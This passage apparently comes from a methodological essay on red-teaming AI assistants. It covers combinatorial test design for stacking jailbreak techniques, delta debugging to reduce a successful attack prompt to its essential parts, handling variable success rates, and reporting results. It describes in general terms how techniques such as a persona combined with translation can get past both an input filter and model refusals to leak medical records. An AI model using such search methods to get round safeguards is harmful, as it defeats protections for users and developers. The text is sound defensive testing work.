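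Some combinations make no sense, such as sending an email before any draft exists or using two encodings in one prompt. The tester should enter these as constraints before generating the array, because deleting the invalid tests afterwards also deletes valid pairs that appear nowhere else.

Order also matters when the budget won't cover every test. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers often put a suite in order when they can run only part of it. For a security test, it makes sense to start with the combinations that could lead to the most serious outcomes.

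The 24 prompts should be only part of the sample. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, combinations chosen by a red-teamer were far more successful than random ones, so the sample should also include combinations that an experienced person expects to work. The array then tests combinations that this person might overlook.

A covering array finds candidate combinations but doesn't measure how the techniques affect each other. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the same criticism of these methods in deep learning, that they aim for coverage and don't predict the effect of a combination. A promising pair should go into a small factorial experiment on new requests.

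The tester also has to decide when to try larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues suggest starting with pairs and combining more factors each round until a round finds no new errors, with one further round as an optional check. For attack prompts, the tester first needs to reduce each successful prompt to the techniques that made it work, because a prompt with three techniques may have needed only one.

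### Shrinking a failure with delta debugging

Delta debugging automatically removes parts of an input to find out which parts are needed to trigger a failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser. They reduced the 95 user actions before the crash to the three that mattered, and 896 lines of web page code to the single line that caused the crash. The whole case study took 139 automated tests.

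In their vocabulary, a test "fails" if the program crashes. For a red team, the equivalent is an attack that succeeds. The algorithm works like this:

1. Split the input into two parts and test each one. If either still causes the failure, keep that part and start again.
2. If neither does, remove one part at a time and test what remains. If the failure survives, keep the shorter input. (With only two parts, this repeats the tests in step 1.)
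3. If nothing worked, split the input into smaller parts and repeat.
4. Stop when the parts are single components and no single one can go.

Suppose a successful prompt has four components, A to D, and only B and D together cause the failure. The tester doesn't know this yet. The tests run as follows:

| Test | Components | Attack | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Blocked | Try the other half |
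| 2 | C, D | Blocked | Split into single components |
| 3 to 6 | A, B, C and D, each alone | Blocked | Remove one component at a time |
| 7 | B, C, D | Succeeds | Drop A |
| 8 | B, D | Succeeds | Drop C |

The earlier tests showed that neither B nor D works alone, so the search ends after eight tests. A tester who already has the isolated results needs to run only four new tests.

For a prompt this short, removing one component at a time from the start would have been even quicker. It takes five tests, or three if the isolated results are already available. Splitting in halves helps when there are many components and few of them matter, as in a forty-turn conversation. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) lists newer versions of this method that follow the structure of the input or first remove the elements that seem least likely to matter. Following the structure makes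 sense for prompts too, so the tester should remove whole techniques or turns, because half a sentence rarely means anything.

Zeller and Hildebrandt call the result 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single component makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest possible cause or the only one. If A alone had also worked in the example, the search would have kept A and B after the first test, then A, and stopped without finding B and D. After repairing the weakness to A, the developer has to rerun the original prompt, which would still succeed because of B and D.

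Tests of prompts often have an unresolved outcome. If the tester removes a glossary but leaves the coded words it explains, the model may return a muddled answer. The request may be unreadable without the glossary, so this result doesn't show that the glossary weakened the defence. Marking such results as unresolved keeps the developer from designing a repair around the glossary.

### When the same prompt gives different results

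The eight tests above assume that a prompt always succeeds or always fails. Suppose instead that any version with both B and D succeeds 60% of the time and every other version fails. If the tester tries each version once, the search narrows the prompt to B and D about half the time. Otherwise it also keeps one or two irrelevant components, because a version with both B and D happened to fail.

Repeating each version ten times and accepting any success causes the opposite error. If B alone succeeds 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and the tester may conclude that D wasn't needed.

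A better rule is to compare success rates. If the original prompt succeeds 60% of the time, the tester can run each shorter version 30 times and keep it if it succeeds at least nine times, which is half the original rate. A version that still works 60% of the time will almost always pass, and one that works 5% of the time will almost never pass. The eight tests then take 240 attempts. The tester should compare every version with the original prompt, because accepting half the rate of the *previous* version could let the rate fall unnoticed from 60% to 30% and then to 15%.

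*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) presents a similar method for an elevator control system and a small mobile robot. The basic version also runs every candidate 30 times. It groups the failures and uses statistical tests to check whether the candidate causes the same kind of failure about as often as the original.

The grouping also matters for an assistant. In one run, the medical record may leave by email, and in another, the model may copy it into a reply. These failures involve different layers, so the tester should reduce them separately. Valle and colleagues concentrate on the most frequent group, assuming that it is the most critical, but in a security test the rarest failure may be the worst.

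To save time, they also built versions that run each candidate once and continue if the original failure appears, using the 30 repeats only if it doesn't. For prompts, this shortcut can accept a weak version after one lucky success, so the tester should always give the final version the full number of attempts and go back a step if its success rate is too low.

They found that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation. They didn't test language models, but the same seems plausible for long scenarios with an AI agent, where each extra step gives the agent another chance to deviate.

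The reduction uses only one request, so the tester should run B and D on other requests, with and without each component, before calling them the cause of a general weakness.

### Repair and rerun

Zeller and Hildebrandt recommend simplifying the input every time a test fails. When they wrote, Mozilla's developers had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. One minimal case can represent several reports that differ only in irrelevant details, and this probably also holds for a red team's hundreds of successful prompts. Simplifying the prompts and grouping them by cause shows the developer how many separate repairs to plan.

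The reduction shows which parts of the prompt matter, but not which layer of defence to change. If B is a persona and D is a translation, the developer could extend the safety training to that language, improve the input filter, or require approval before any medical record leaves the company. A defence ablation helps the developer choose between these options.

After the change, the tester should run:

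- the reduced prompt, to check that the repair works;
- the original prompt, in case it contained another cause;
- new wordings of B and D, in case the repair only recognises the old ones;
- all the isolated tests and a sample of the combined ones, since a change to one layer can weaken another;
- the harmless requests, including harmless translated ones.

Some of the requests should also be new. If the reduced prompt is blocked but the original still succeeds, the tester reduces the original again.

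### When to start with a combined test

An upcoming release decision is one good reason to change the order. The developer needs to know whether the whole system can fail seriously, and a combined prompt that reliably causes serious harm is enough to delay the release, even if nobody yet knows why it works. If time is short, the tester should begin with the strongest known combinations and the most serious scenarios. If none of these attacks succeeds, the result supports release, but only with regard to the kinds of attack tested.

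Isolated tests can also miss weaknesses when layers of defence overlap. Suppose translation gets a request past the input filter but the model refuses it, while a persona would persuade the model but the filter stops the prompt first. Both isolated tests end in a block, although the combination might get past both layers. If a test copy of the system records what each layer would have done, the tester can look for such pairs in the logs and try them before any others.

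If a system keeps notes, approvals or other state, the tester should start with a scenario long enough for that state to affect the outcome.

When every isolated result is near zero, more isolated tests of the same techniques will add little. Running the harmless controls first rules out prompts that the model can't read as the cause. If the controls work, combinations are the sensible next step because they can still succeed, as the combined attack on Llama3-8B with StruQ did.

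In all four cases, the isolated tests still have a use later, when the tester has to explain what the combined test found.

### Two objections to dividing the work

An isolated test is meant to help a developer find what to repair, not to imitate an attacker. A doctor may likewise test one allergen at a time although patients meet many at once. Isolated tests sometimes find the best attack too, as they did with fictional framing. But people mostly mix techniques when they choose for themselves, as the students in Rome did, so a developer who published only isolated results could make a system look safer than it is.

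The reverse objection, that combined tests don't show what to fix, is fair when a report contains only a combined ASR. It applies much less if the tester saves the prompts, reduces them and records which layer let them through. Some repairs also work without a full explanation. If the assistant can't send medical records outside the company, it matters less which wording led the model to try. A developer can set such a limit immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

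For a team with a small budget, I would not split the money evenly between isolated and combined tests. In the example above, the twelve isolated tests take 6,000 attempts and the 48 three-technique prompts take 24,000, so most of the money will go to combinations anyway.

### What a report should state

Another team can interpret and repeat a test only if the report gives:

- the model version, system prompt, tools and layers, with the threshold of each filter;
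- the source, number and severity of the requests, and any that the testers removed;
- what each technique consisted of, whether a template or a rewriting model added it, and in which order;
- the share of final prompts in which every technique persisted;
- how the testers chose the combinations, and how many they tried, including the unsuccessful ones;
- the attempts per request, the sampling settings, and whether one success was enough;
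- the judge, its rule and its error rates for plain and altered prompts;
- the counts for the plain request, each technique alone and the combination, on the same requests;
- the results for harmless requests;
- the layer or stage at which each attack stopped, where known;
- any change to the system during the test.

A single coverage figure is useful for choosing combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate the share of *t*-way combinations that any set of tests includes, even if it was not designed as a covering array. A red team could report that its prompts included 50 of the 66 pairs, and that for 31 of these pairs both techniques persisted in at least 20 prompts.

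Test software can hide some of the other details. In Strands Agents, most strategies stop attacking by default when a reply scores 0.7 or 0.8, but the threshold for counting a breach is 0.3. A reply that scores 0.5 therefore counts as a breach but doesn't end the attack. The software also limits every conversation to 50 turns, without warning, even if the tester asked for more. A team that reports "up to 100 turns" may therefore have run no more than 50.

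A test programme should address carried-over state separately. One of the toolkit's strategies tries several scripts in the same session, so if the system remembers the conversation, the later scripts follow earlier refusals. The documentation describes the resulting success rate as a lower bound. Resetting the system between scripts would give a different figure.

The exact prompts are the hardest to share because publishing working prompts helps attackers, but technique names alone are not enough, as the two versions of fake completion showed. Bugnot and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the developers before publication and withheld the details that would make the attacks easy to use. A red team can similarly publish the classes of technique and the counts, and give the developer and other testers restricted access to the saved prompts and logs.
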